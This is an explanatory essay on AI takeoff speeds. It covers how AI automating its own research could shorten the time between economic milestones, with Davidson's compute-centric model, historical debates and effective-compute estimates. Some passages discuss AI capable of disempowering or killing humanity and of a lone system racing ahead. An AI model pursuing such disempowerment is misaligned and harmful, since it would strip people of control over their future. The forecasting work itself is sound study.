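# How automating AI research could shorten the time between AI's economic milestones

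## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do, in part or in full, AI research and development tasks that people did before. Small cases go back some years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists systems that found better ways to train neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. He also lists later systems that write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. The subject attracts attention because it could create a feedback loop, in which an AI system that helps build its successor may make it arrive sooner, and the successor may then help more with the next one.

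If AI has taken over much of AI research by the time it could do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks, it may be able to do all of them within a few years or less, sooner than if people had kept doing the research themselves. A cognitive task is any part of a job that happens in the brain or that someone could in principle do remotely. The *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include taking in the sights and sounds of the fault and deciding what to do about it. AI "could do" a task if it is capable enough, and can run in enough copies, to replace people at it profitably and with at most a year of adjustment, whether or not anyone has made the switch.

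The argument for this has four premises and a conclusion, each with its own test.

1. AI research is mostly cognitive work, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. Experiments also use up computation, and a check for bottlenecks in research tests how much that exception matters.
2. AI may take over this work earlier than most other work. The test is to compare what AI already does inside AI companies with how close the economy is to the 20% milestone.
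3. When AI does research, AI progress speeds up. A calculation from AI's share of research tasks gives the size of the effect, a test for diminishing returns shows whether it lasts, and measurements at AI companies check both.
4. Faster progress brings the remaining tasks within reach sooner. How much sooner depends on the distance between the milestones and on the pace without AI help, so an estimate of those two tests this premise.
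5. Therefore the interval between economic milestones shrinks. The choice of milestones affects this conclusion, and it carries over to the actual economy only after an allowance for slow adoption.

Early automation of research strengthens the argument but is not strictly necessary to it, because AI that took over research no sooner than other work would still speed up its own development. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) guessed that by the time AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy, it would have automated 20% of those in AI research on a conservative view, and 40% on a somewhat aggressive one. Assuming that AGI (AI that can readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional) arrives by 2100, he gave a 25% chance that AI would go from 20% of cognitive tasks in the economy to 100% in less than a year,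 and a 50% chance that it would do so in less than three. When he measured the same interval in AI research tasks, the chances fell to about 10% and 30%. The difference is roughly what early automation contributes, in his judgement, though he warned that his probabilities were not robust.

### Why AI research might come early

A machine can check many of the results of AI research, for example by running a program's tests or comparing a new model's error rate with the old one's. This matters because, as Ord notes, much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can confirm. There is also plenty of code to learn from, and the work mostly requires no handling of physical objects. But some of the work has no clean automatic score, and Ord warns that performance may level off there. For example,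 nobody can immediately compute whether a research question deserves three months of a team's time.

*When AI starts writing itself*, a 2025 article on the news site Transformer, reported two doubts of this kind. Charles Foster of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discussed his colleagues' test of AI on self-contained research problems that were easy to check. He saw a big gap between doing well on those problems and doing AI research. Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that builds training data for automating software work, went further. He said that models were still very far from handling fairly simple software tasks alone, and that full automation of AI research would be "dramatically, vastly more difficult". His claim about software tasks is now out of date. METR also measures how long a computer task AI systems can complete, counted in the time a person would need, and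 Ord notes that this length has grown exponentially or perhaps faster in recent years. But he adds that even an unlimited length would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, which is close to Foster's point.

Davidson expected AI researchers to automate their own work first because they know it better than they know accountancy or law. They also don't need customers to agree and, so far, need little permission from regulators. This advantage could disappear. Davidson thought growing concern about the risks might lead people to slow down deliberately, and Ord discusses possible responses to AI that improves AI, including legislation, company policies and monthly limits on capability gains.

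A developer also gains directly from automating AI research, because it can use a strong new model to help develop the next one and pull ahead of its rivals. Davidson thought some companies might choose this over selling the model, but he did not expect them to neglect sales entirely, since revenue attracts the investment that pays for research.

In a 2023 essay about Davidson's work on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described the most serious doubt. Sceptics argue that the first few thousand AI researchers would do everything that can be done without a new training run or chip factory, leaving the rest idle until the run ends or the factory opens. If they are right, AI could take over nearly all of the thinking in AI research early on, and progress would still speed up only a little.

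### Effective compute, task share and two kinds of takeoff

Davidson measured AI progress in effective compute, which is the physical computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose a company trains its next model with twice as much computation, and its researchers have found methods that need only a third as much computation to reach the same performance. The new model has six times as much effective compute as the old one. Only the doubling required more time on chips, so fast AI researchers could speed up progress even while the supply of chips grows slowly.

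One weakness of the scale is that it ranks all AI systems along a single line, on the assumption that more effective compute brings more ability. But AI may be very good at some tasks and poor at others, and Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would make current methods succeed at every kind of intellectual work.

Task share is the fraction of tasks that AI performs, or could perform, in research or in the economy. Counting tasks one by one would make a rare task weigh as much as a common one, so the *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by pay in 2020:

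weight of a task = total pay that people earned while doing it ÷ total pay that people earned

If an economy pays $100 billion a year for cognitive work, including $5 billion for proofreading and $15 billion for routine coding, then AI that could do only those two tasks would have a task share of 20%. Automating a task also requires running enough copies of the AI. If there were only enough chips to run a single proofreader, AI could do the task but not automate it.

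Capabilities takeoff is how fast AI's abilities grow, and impact takeoff is how fast its effects on the world grow. Suppose a new model can do all of a bookkeeper's job, but firms take ten years to hand the job over. The new ability counts towards capabilities takeoff immediately and towards impact takeoff gradually over the decade. Impact can also grow faster than capabilities. For example, rules might keep capable AI out of the economy for years and then be lifted all at once, so that its effects grow faster than its abilities did. Some well-known definitions of takeoff, such as Paul Christiano's test of how quickly world output doubles, measure impact.

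The time between when AI *could* automate 20% of tasks and when it *could* automate 100% measures growth in capabilities. The feedback loop, however, depends on AI's impact, because a model speeds up research only if researchers use it. Davidson expected impact to follow capabilities fairly closely within AI research, for much the same reasons that he expected AI research to be automated early. He expected a longer lag in the wider economy, at least if the AI does what its developers intend.

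### Where the argument came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued that this machine could design better ones and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, a prediction Vernor Vinge quotes in his essay *Technological Singularity*.

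Good's predicted date was wrong, and his reasoning had a gap. A machine that can design a better one might take decades to do it, or each new machine might improve on the last by less until progress nearly stops. Good also started from a machine that already surpassed everyone at everything, while the modern argument starts much earlier, with AI that does some research tasks and people who do the rest.

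In a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how fast the loop might run. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Yudkowsky's case rested on what happens when the output of a process becomes its input. If a bond's owner spends the interest, the total earned grows in a straight line, but if the owner uses it to buy more bonds, the total grows exponentially. In symbols, y = f(t), where progress depends only on time, becomes dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on how much there has been already. Human brains had stayed much the same while science advanced, but AI would be able to improve the system doing the thinking. Yudkowsky expected this either to stop almost at once or to carry a single system far beyond everyone else in "weeks or hours". He thought a pace in between, one that people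 could follow, would need an implausibly exact balance.

Hanson answered with the case of Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s led a skilled team that built computer tools in order to build better computer tools. The team produced the mouse and working hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never took over anything. Hanson argued that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. He too expected very fast growth once machines could do human work, but he expected it across a whole economy whose members trade with and copy one another. He later likened the idea of one system racing ahead alone to a "super-villain comic book plot", in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser quotes.

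The retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions that events had since settled and put Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before computer emulations of human brains. But improvements spread easily from one AI project to another, and computation mattered far more than he had expected. This counts heavily against a lone system transforming itself in hours, since it would need a great many chips, but much less against a whole industry with plenty of chips speeding up over a few years.

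*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated the matter as an open problem. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement one gets by putting an improvement in thinking back to work. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to k new ones. With k below one the reaction dies out, with k slightly above one it grows steadily, and with k well above one it explodes. The reactor of 1942 had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons were released late. If all of them had been released immediately, the same k would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The time each cycle takes can therefore matter as much as the gain per cycle, and for AI that time includes training runs, which may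 last months.

Davidson estimated the time between milestones in 2023 with a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. It builds on Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast of when training runs would become large enough to produce AGI. Bio Anchors assumed that hardware and algorithms improve at a steady rate, but in Davidson's simulation they improve faster as more money and AI labour go into research. According to the summary that Coefficient Giving published, his best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, and the simulation's median run took three years to get from one to the other. Many of the inputs are guesses, as Alexander pointed out, but stating them as numbers lets critics identify which ones are wrong.

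### Why gradual progress can still be fast

AI could overtake human workers within a few years without a sudden breakthrough, because continuous progress can still be fast. People often assume otherwise because they confuse a steep slope with a jump. Alexander compares this kind of progress to Mount Everest, whose face is very steep even though no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away.

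The arithmetic is short. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then

years needed = log(distance) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Davidson thought that effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year between the two milestones, and possibly a hundredfold. If getting from the first to the second requires a 10,000-fold increase, it takes a little under six years at a steady fivefold a year and two years at a hundredfold. A smaller increase would take less time at either rate. Even with no sudden break in the trend, Davidson gave about a 15% chance that the interval would last less than a year. He also gave about a 40% chance that it would last more than five years, mainly because AI might be able to do the easiest fifth of tasks long before it could do the hardest.

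The argument also does not need unlimited growth. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time for one trip round the loop can shrink towards zero. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, stay there for a while and then level off. The interval between the milestones could fall entirely within the period of acceleration.

The interval can also be short even if AGI arrives late. In Davidson's model, for a given difficulty of building AGI, AGI arrives about three years later when the interval is two years shorter. This is because AI good enough to help much with research appears later, so people have to do more of the earlier work without it.

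## Choosing the milestones that start and stop the clock

An estimate of takeoff speed means little without a defined start and end. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that AI would go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them in about three years. He also guessed that going from actual use of AI in 20% of economic tasks to use in more than 95% would take about ten years, provided the AI does what its developers intend. And he expected less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, which is AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. All three estimates belong to the same forecast, but quoting only one could make Davidson seem to expect a slow takeoff or a very fast one.

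The words "slow" and "fast" have the same problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The research group AI Impacts quotes these definitions and adds that people are usually vague about what has to happen for a takeoff to count. Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, so his interval starts roughly where Davidson's main interval stops.

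Most forecasters base their milestones on economic growth, the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, or the automation of AI research.

### Economic growth

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test that uses only world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently, so even a slow takeoff would be far outside modern experience. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. He argued that someone can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the full version, and that a slightly worse AGI would already transform the economy.

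The test depends on the order of two events and gives no length of time. The *Takeoff speeds report* turns it into a number by comparing the length of each doubling of world output with the length of the one before. If successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios between them are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson called ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was a ratio of about 2 each time, while Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 and then ratios slightly below 2. In the historical data Davidson used, no ratio since the year 1100 was above 3, although he notes there may have been one above 4 around the agricultural revolution.

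A takeoff can pass the test for slowness and still be abrupt. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* shows this with a simple model in which AI output triples every year and can fully replace human output. In the version below, human output stays at 100 units.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
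| 2 | 100 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output nearly doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. It then doubles in the fifth year. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, even though AI goes from 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

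Another option is to time how long growth takes to rise from one rate to a higher one. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, gave the example of growth rising from 5% to 30% a year, though in the longer report he used 5% to 20%. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate, and he excluded rebounds from wars and disasters. He thought people would be struggling to keep up with events at 20%. An economy doubles in about 14 years at 5% growth, 3.8 years at 20%, and 2.6 years at 30%.

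Governments already measure growth, and it correlates with other things people care about, such as military power and technological progress. But it may reflect AI's abilities poorly. Building a house takes materials and equipment that no amount of thinking can replace, so the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests that going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise world output by much less than a factor of two. Growth may also respond late, after AI already has dangerous abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar argument in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, where he criticizes Christiano's test, among others. Growth is therefore a reasonable measure of impact takeoff but a poor measure of capabilities takeoff.

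### What "could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks" means

Each part of this phrase affects the date on which Davidson's main measure starts the clock.

The percentage refers to tasks, weighted by what people earned for doing them in 2020. Readers can easily mistake it for a percentage of jobs. Alexander's essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, for example, describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of all human jobs. If every job in an office consists of ten equally paid tasks, and AI can do two of the tasks in each job, then AI can do 20% of the tasks but none of the jobs in full. Anyone waiting for a fifth of jobs to become fully automatable would therefore start the clock too late.

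"Readily" means that switching to AI is profitable and takes at most a year of adjustment if organisations make it a priority. If an insurer would have to spend three years rebuilding its records before AI could process its claims, AI cannot yet readily process them.

This condition probably delays the first milestone more than the last. A firm usually has to redesign a job to automate part of it, but AI that can do the whole job can take over with less reorganization. AI therefore has to be fairly capable before it can readily automate even 20% of tasks, which brings the two milestones closer together.

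"Could automate" lies between two other conditions, which the *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates with email. Suppose that people write a billion emails a day.

| Milestone | What it requires for email |
|---|---|
| AI can perform the task | One copy of an AI system can readily write emails as well as people do |
| AI could automate the task | There are also enough chips to run copies that write more than a billion emails a day |
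| AI has automated the task | People have actually handed over the writing |

Davidson defined AGI by the first condition, so a single copy would be enough. His main measure uses the second, but switching between the two usually changed his results by less than a year, because his simulations usually had enough chips to run the AI. The exception is when AGI takes relatively little computation to train. It would then arrive while chips were still fairly scarce, and there might be too few to replace everyone.

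The third condition can come years after the second, so mixing them distorts the forecast. Suppose AI could automate 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033, but organisations actually automate 20% in 2032 and nearly all in 2042.

| Start of the clock | End of the clock | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Could automate 20% | Could automate 100% | 3 years |
| Has automated 20% | Has automated nearly 100% | 10 years |
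| Has automated 20% | Could automate 100% | 1 year |
| Could automate 20% | Has automated nearly 100% | 12 years |

Davidson discussed a mixed interval of this kind, from AI that actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output to AI capable of killing everyone. He thought it could be many years shorter than his simulation suggested, because slow adoption delays only the starting milestone. The interval might even be negative, meaning that AI would become capable of killing everyone before it added $10 trillion a year.

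### Why 20%, and why 100%

Davidson admitted that 20% was a fairly arbitrary starting point. He thought 5% was too low because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could reach it. He thought 50% was too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then, and the clock would miss part of the change.

The 20% milestone also corresponds to a sum of money. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and workers receive about half of it. If AI could do a fifth of their work, then

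$100 trillion × 1/2 × 1/5 = $10 trillion a year

This is roughly what AI could add to world output if organisations used it wherever it was profitable and practical within a year. Davidson thought the figure was a little high in one respect, because AI alone cannot do the physical part of many of the tasks. But AI would probably do more of each task than the people it replaced, and would also speed up investment and technical progress. By the same conversion, 1% of tasks is worth about $0.5 trillion a year.

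The $10 trillion is a potential gain, so AI could have reached 20% even if the gain does not appear in economic statistics. It is also not a forecast of AI companies' revenue, because AI may add more to output than customers pay for it.

The endpoint of 100% has a clearer meaning, because AI could then replace all human cognitive work. Davidson believed that AI at that stage could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. But 100% may be too late an endpoint for someone preparing for that danger, because Davidson expected AI to gain this ability somewhat earlier, once it could perform more than 60% and probably more than 85% of cognitive tasks. A strict 100% also makes the measured length of takeoff depend heavily on the last few tasks. If AI were stuck at 98% for five years, the measured takeoff would be five years longer, even though most of the change in AI's abilities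 had already happened.

One way to avoid choosing a starting milestone is to count backwards from the end. A slide deck about the same model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, does this in reply to the objection that 20% is arbitrary. In the median simulation results, world output is doubling every 21 years when full automation is ten years away. The doubling time falls to 8.4 years at five years away, 2.4 years at two years away, and 0.7 years at one year away. These growth rates are probably too high, because the simulation has no delay between developing AI and using it. But they show how the pace changes along the way, which a single interval doesn't.

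### Weaknesses of the task share

The task share is hard to observe because it covers all AI systems and all cognitive work, whereas most tests of AI measure how well one system does at a narrow set of problems. The *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that measures like the task share may involve concepts that come from a growth model and have little grounding in reality. This is probably the most serious weakness for comparing forecasts, since two people could agree about everything AI can do today and still disagree about whether the clock has started.

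Davidson listed further problems in notes to the version that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published. One is that the economy has no fixed set of tasks, since new ones appear over time and AI will help to create some of them. Most people worked in agriculture in 1700, and Davidson thought that machines and other methods may since have automated more than 80% of that era's cognitive tasks without getting close to automating everything people do now. AI might likewise automate 20% of the tasks of 2020, perhaps gradually over decades, by methods that could not be extended to the rest. Reaching 20% would then not be a sign that 100% was near.

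Automated tasks also tend to shrink as a share of spending, which economists associate with William Baumol. When a task becomes cheap, people may buy more of it and still spend less on it in total, while work that only people can do takes up more of the budget. Agriculture has shrunk as a share of the economy in this way, and healthcare and education have grown. Suppose AI automates tasks that made up $20 billion of the $100 billion paid for cognitive work in 2020. If spending on those tasks then falls to $5 billion and spending on other cognitive work rises to $95 billion, the automated tasks' share is 20% with 2020 weights but 5% with current ones. Fixed weights keep this shift in spending from hiding AI's progress, but they become less informative about the economy as it changes.

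Davidson's measure of what AI can perform leaves out the cost of running it. He justified this with a rough calculation. In 2023, renting a powerful AI chip cost about $1 an hour, and ten of them could roughly match a common estimate of the human brain's calculations per second, so human-level AI might cost about $10 an hour to run. He expected the price of computation to keep falling. But heavy demand for chips could push it up, and the first AI system able to do a task might need far more computation than later ones. If so, the date when automation becomes profitable matters more than the date when AI can first do the task.

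Finally, whether AI can do a task may depend on whether neighbouring tasks are already automated. For example, approving invoices may be much easier for AI once other software produces them all in one format. Davidson did not model this dependence, which could make the share of tasks AI can do rise in bursts.

### Milestones within AI research

A forecaster can also apply the same percentages to tasks in AI research, so that the milestones more directly track the automation driving the feedback loop. Milestones can also measure output. The *Takeoff speeds report* suggests timing the period between when people and AI together produce twice as much cognitive work as people would alone and when they produce ten times as much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses milestones based on what AI can do, such as all the coding at an AI company.

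The time between milestones can depend on whether they track automation in AI research or in the general economy. In Davidson's simulation, the median time from 20% to 100% automation was 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in AI research, which includes work on software and chips. The longer time for research seems backwards, because many of the simulation's runs assume that research is easier to automate.

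This is because AI can do 20% of research tasks before it can do 20% of tasks in the general economy. When it reaches the research milestone, AI has not yet sped up progress by much, so the research clock includes a slow early period. By the time it reaches the economy's milestone, AI may have automated most research and made progress much faster, so the economy's clock covers mainly the fast period.

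| | 20% | 100% | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | January 2030 | May 2034 | 4.3 years |
| General economy | September 2031 | August 2034 | 2.9 years |

In this example, research reaches the starting milestone 20 months before the economy does, but reaches the ending milestone only three months before. The research interval is therefore 17 months longer. This does not mean that research is harder to automate, since it reaches both milestones first.

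People disagree about how large these leads will be. The post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* gives several reasons to expect research to be ahead, including that AI companies can train on private records of their own coding, and that fields such as surgery need very high reliability, which may delay their automation. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, because research depends on skills such as acting independently and keeping track of long projects. The two arguments are largely compatible, because research could be well ahead at 20% and only slightly ahead at 100%.

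*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts a similar pattern for a different reason. AI companies are always under pressure to automate their own research, so progress in automating it should be fairly steady. Work that is less profitable to automate may change little until AI research has been automated, and then change quickly.

### A checklist for judging milestones

1. **Both ends.** Look for a stated start and a stated end. "A three-year takeoff" could refer to the years before AGI or the years after it.
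2. **Ability or use.** Check whether each end refers to what AI can perform, what it could automate or what it has automated. If the ends differ, delays in adoption make the interval longer or shorter.
3. **The tasks and their weights.** Find out whether the percentage covers the whole economy, cognitive work or AI research, whether it counts tasks or jobs, and which year's pay sets the weights.
4. **Cost and effort.** "AI can do it" should come with a limit on price and on the time organisations have to adjust.
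5. **Sensitivity.** Move the start to 10% or 30%, and the end to 95%. If the interval changes a lot, the choice of milestones accounts for much of the result.
6. **Evidence.** Ask what someone could observe that would show the clock had started. Without an answer, nobody can check the forecast until the interval is nearly over.

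## Estimating the distance between milestones and the pace without AI help

Once a forecaster has chosen two milestones, the next step is to estimate the distance between them in effective compute and the speed at which effective compute grows in the largest training run. Stating both in orders of magnitude (OOMs), where one OOM is a factor of ten, turns the earlier formula with logarithms into one division:

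years = distance ÷ speed

A 10,000-fold increase is 4 OOMs, and fivefold growth is 0.7 OOMs, because 10^0.7 is about 5.

This baseline leaves out any help from AI. Davidson described it as roughly how long takeoff would last if developers only demonstrated the AI and nobody put it to work.

### Evidence about the distance

Davidson called the distance the effective FLOP gap. It is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single calculation on a chip. Nobody had trained either kind of AI, so he inferred the gap from five kinds of indirect evidence.

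The compute needed to train AGI sets an upper bound on the gap between the 20% milestone and AGI. His median guess was that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while the largest training run so far had used about 3 × 10^24. Existing AI had not reached the 20% milestone, so the gap had to be smaller than the 11.5 OOMs between those two numbers. (His summary says 7.5, which looks like a slip.) He also thought that 300 times as much effective compute as that run, about 10^27 FLOP, would not be enough to reach 20%, which lowers the bound to 9 OOMs.

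Earlier models give some idea of how much an OOM improves AI. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size. That suggests a factor of 300 × 300 = 90,000, or about 5 OOMs. Projections from test results also suggested that, as models grew, they would solve some language benchmarks about 4 OOMs before others, and the tasks in an economy vary more than the questions in those benchmarks.

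Brain size suggests a smaller gap. In people, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase is 24 such steps, which would add about 120 points if the pattern held that far. He thought this would be enough to cross the gap. A model ten times as large might take 100 times as much computation to train, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. If training computation instead grew in line with the computation a brain does over a lifetime of learning, the gap would be 1 OOM. This estimate is probably the weakest of the five because it extends a modest correlation far beyond the size of any human brain. It also ignores the unevenness of AI's abilities, which would widen the gap.

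The gap is also narrower because automating only part of a job is difficult, so AI has to be fairly capable before it reaches even 20%. Davidson did not estimate the size of this effect, but he cited 2018 work by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but all tasks in few, and that firms usually had to redesign jobs to benefit.

Task length might widen the gap. Suppose AI can learn the easiest fifth of cognitive work by practising on ten-second tasks, but needs month-long tasks to learn the hardest. Each practice example for the hardest work would take more than 100,000 times as long, so the gap would be more than 5 OOMs.

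Davidson weighed these clues by judgment. He settled on 4 OOMs and considered anything from about 1 to 8 plausible. He thought a gap below 2 OOMs fitted poorly with how AI had improved with scale, and one much above 5 fitted poorly with the evidence from brains. He ranked the gap second among the inputs that most affected takeoff speed in his simulation, after AGI's training requirements.

Larger training runs have since lowered the upper bound on the gap. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. At tenfold a year, the figure is about 5 × 10^31. If AGI takes 10^36 FLOP and AI could not yet do 20% of tasks in 2025, the gap is less than 7 OOMs at the slower rate and at most just over 4 at the faster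 one. A gap of 8 would require AGI to take more compute to train than Davidson's median estimate.

The distance may also be shorter because a model can make up for less training by thinking longer. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson thought that using this method widely could reduce the training needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs.

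### The pace assumed in 2023

Three things multiply to give the effective compute in the largest training run: the efficiency of the algorithms, the computation each dollar buys, and the dollars spent. Because they multiply, their growth rates in OOMs add:

speed = growth in efficiency + growth in computation per dollar + growth in dollars spent

Davidson expected investment to speed up once people understood AI's economic potential, around when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. He split this investment into world spending on computation and the share of that spending that goes to the largest training run.

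| Source of growth | Assumption for the period after investment speeds up | OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2.2 years | 0.14 |
| Computation per dollar | Doubles every 3 years, then faster | 0.10, rising |
| World spending on computation | Doubles every 3 years | 0.10 |
| Largest run's share of that spending | Roughly doubles every year, up to a limit | 0.31 |

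The total is about 0.65 OOMs a year at first and 0.34 once the share stops growing. Davidson used 0.7 and 0.4, and the gradual improvement in hardware progress would account for much of the difference. (He also described the share as tripling each year, but the growth rate he gave for it, 72% compounded continuously, is closer to doubling.)

He assumed that the growing share would cover 1 of the 4 OOMs in his best-guess gap. Everything else had to cover the other 3:

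3 OOMs ÷ 0.4 OOMs a year = 7.5 years, or about 8

The share grows during the same years, so its growth adds no time. The average speed is 4 OOMs ÷ 8 years, or 0.5 OOMs a year.

If the gap is 2 OOMs, moving a larger share of the world's chips into one training run covers 1 OOM, and the other sources cover the remaining 1 OOM in about two and a half years. Halving the gap therefore cuts the time by about two-thirds, because the larger share is a quick gain that developers can make only once. A gap of 8 OOMs would take more than 17 years on the same assumptions.

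Eight years was also somewhat optimistic compared with Davidson's own model. Without automation, the full simulation took about 12 years to cross the same 4 OOMs, because it included bottlenecks that the short calculation ignores.

### How fast the inputs have actually grown

Training runs have grown faster than this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 OOMs a year. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these two rates give about 5.2-fold growth a year, which already accounts for the growth in training compute, so adding them to that growth would count it twice.

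Investment has grown quickly too. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the year. Much of this pays for serving customers, so the totals are a better guide to what companies could spend on training than to what they do spend on it. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computation is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

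The fivefold trend is less certain for the past two years because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use to train new models. Some of the growth may have gone into research instead of training new models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that large AI companies have put a lot of computation into experiments to find better training methods.

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho compares estimates of how quickly algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. In 2024, he and his colleagues estimated that this computation fell threefold a year for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. Two later studies found similar rates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*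 (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates threefold, based on the falling price of running openly available models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that puts pre-training progress at 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. Ho's current best guess, which covers all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance of it being between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher figure, but it tracks the cheapest model to match each level of ability. Developers who are catching up can learn from existing models, so this figure probably overstates progress at the frontier.

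Part of the problem is a lack of data. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho points out that fitting a line through those two models would imply that training efficiency grows by a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million, per year.

A deeper problem is that the gain from a better algorithm may depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and his colleagues compared the transformer, which today's language models use, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a more than 20,000-fold gain, although their experiments stopped five OOMs below that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates from the same research that changes whose benefit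 did not depend on scale improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023.

If this is right, much of the apparently steady invention came from using a few good ideas in ever larger training runs, and progress would slow if the runs stopped growing. But the research leaves out gains from the later stages of training, and Ho thinks better data may explain most of the overall improvement. In one case he cites, a small model that learned from a larger one kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

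### The interval at current rates

With training compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the speed is 0.70 + 0.48, or about 1.2 OOMs a year. At that speed, a gap of 4 OOMs takes 3.4 years to cross instead of 8. The table gives the interval at other growth rates for the same gap, assuming no further speed-up from AI.

| Growth in training compute | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | Efficiency grows 3-fold | Efficiency grows 10-fold |
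|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year (the trend since 2020) | 4.6 years | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 2.5-fold (the growth in AI chip sales, measured in computing power) | 7.0 years | 4.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 1.49-fold (better chips, same spending) | 11.5 years | 6.2 years | 3.4 years |

Each figure halves if the gap is 2 OOMs and doubles if it is 8 OOMs. The size of the gap creates more uncertainty than algorithmic efficiency does. At the current growth in training compute, moving from the lowest efficiency estimate in the table to the highest roughly halves the interval, while moving from a gap of 8 OOMs to 1 divides it by eight.

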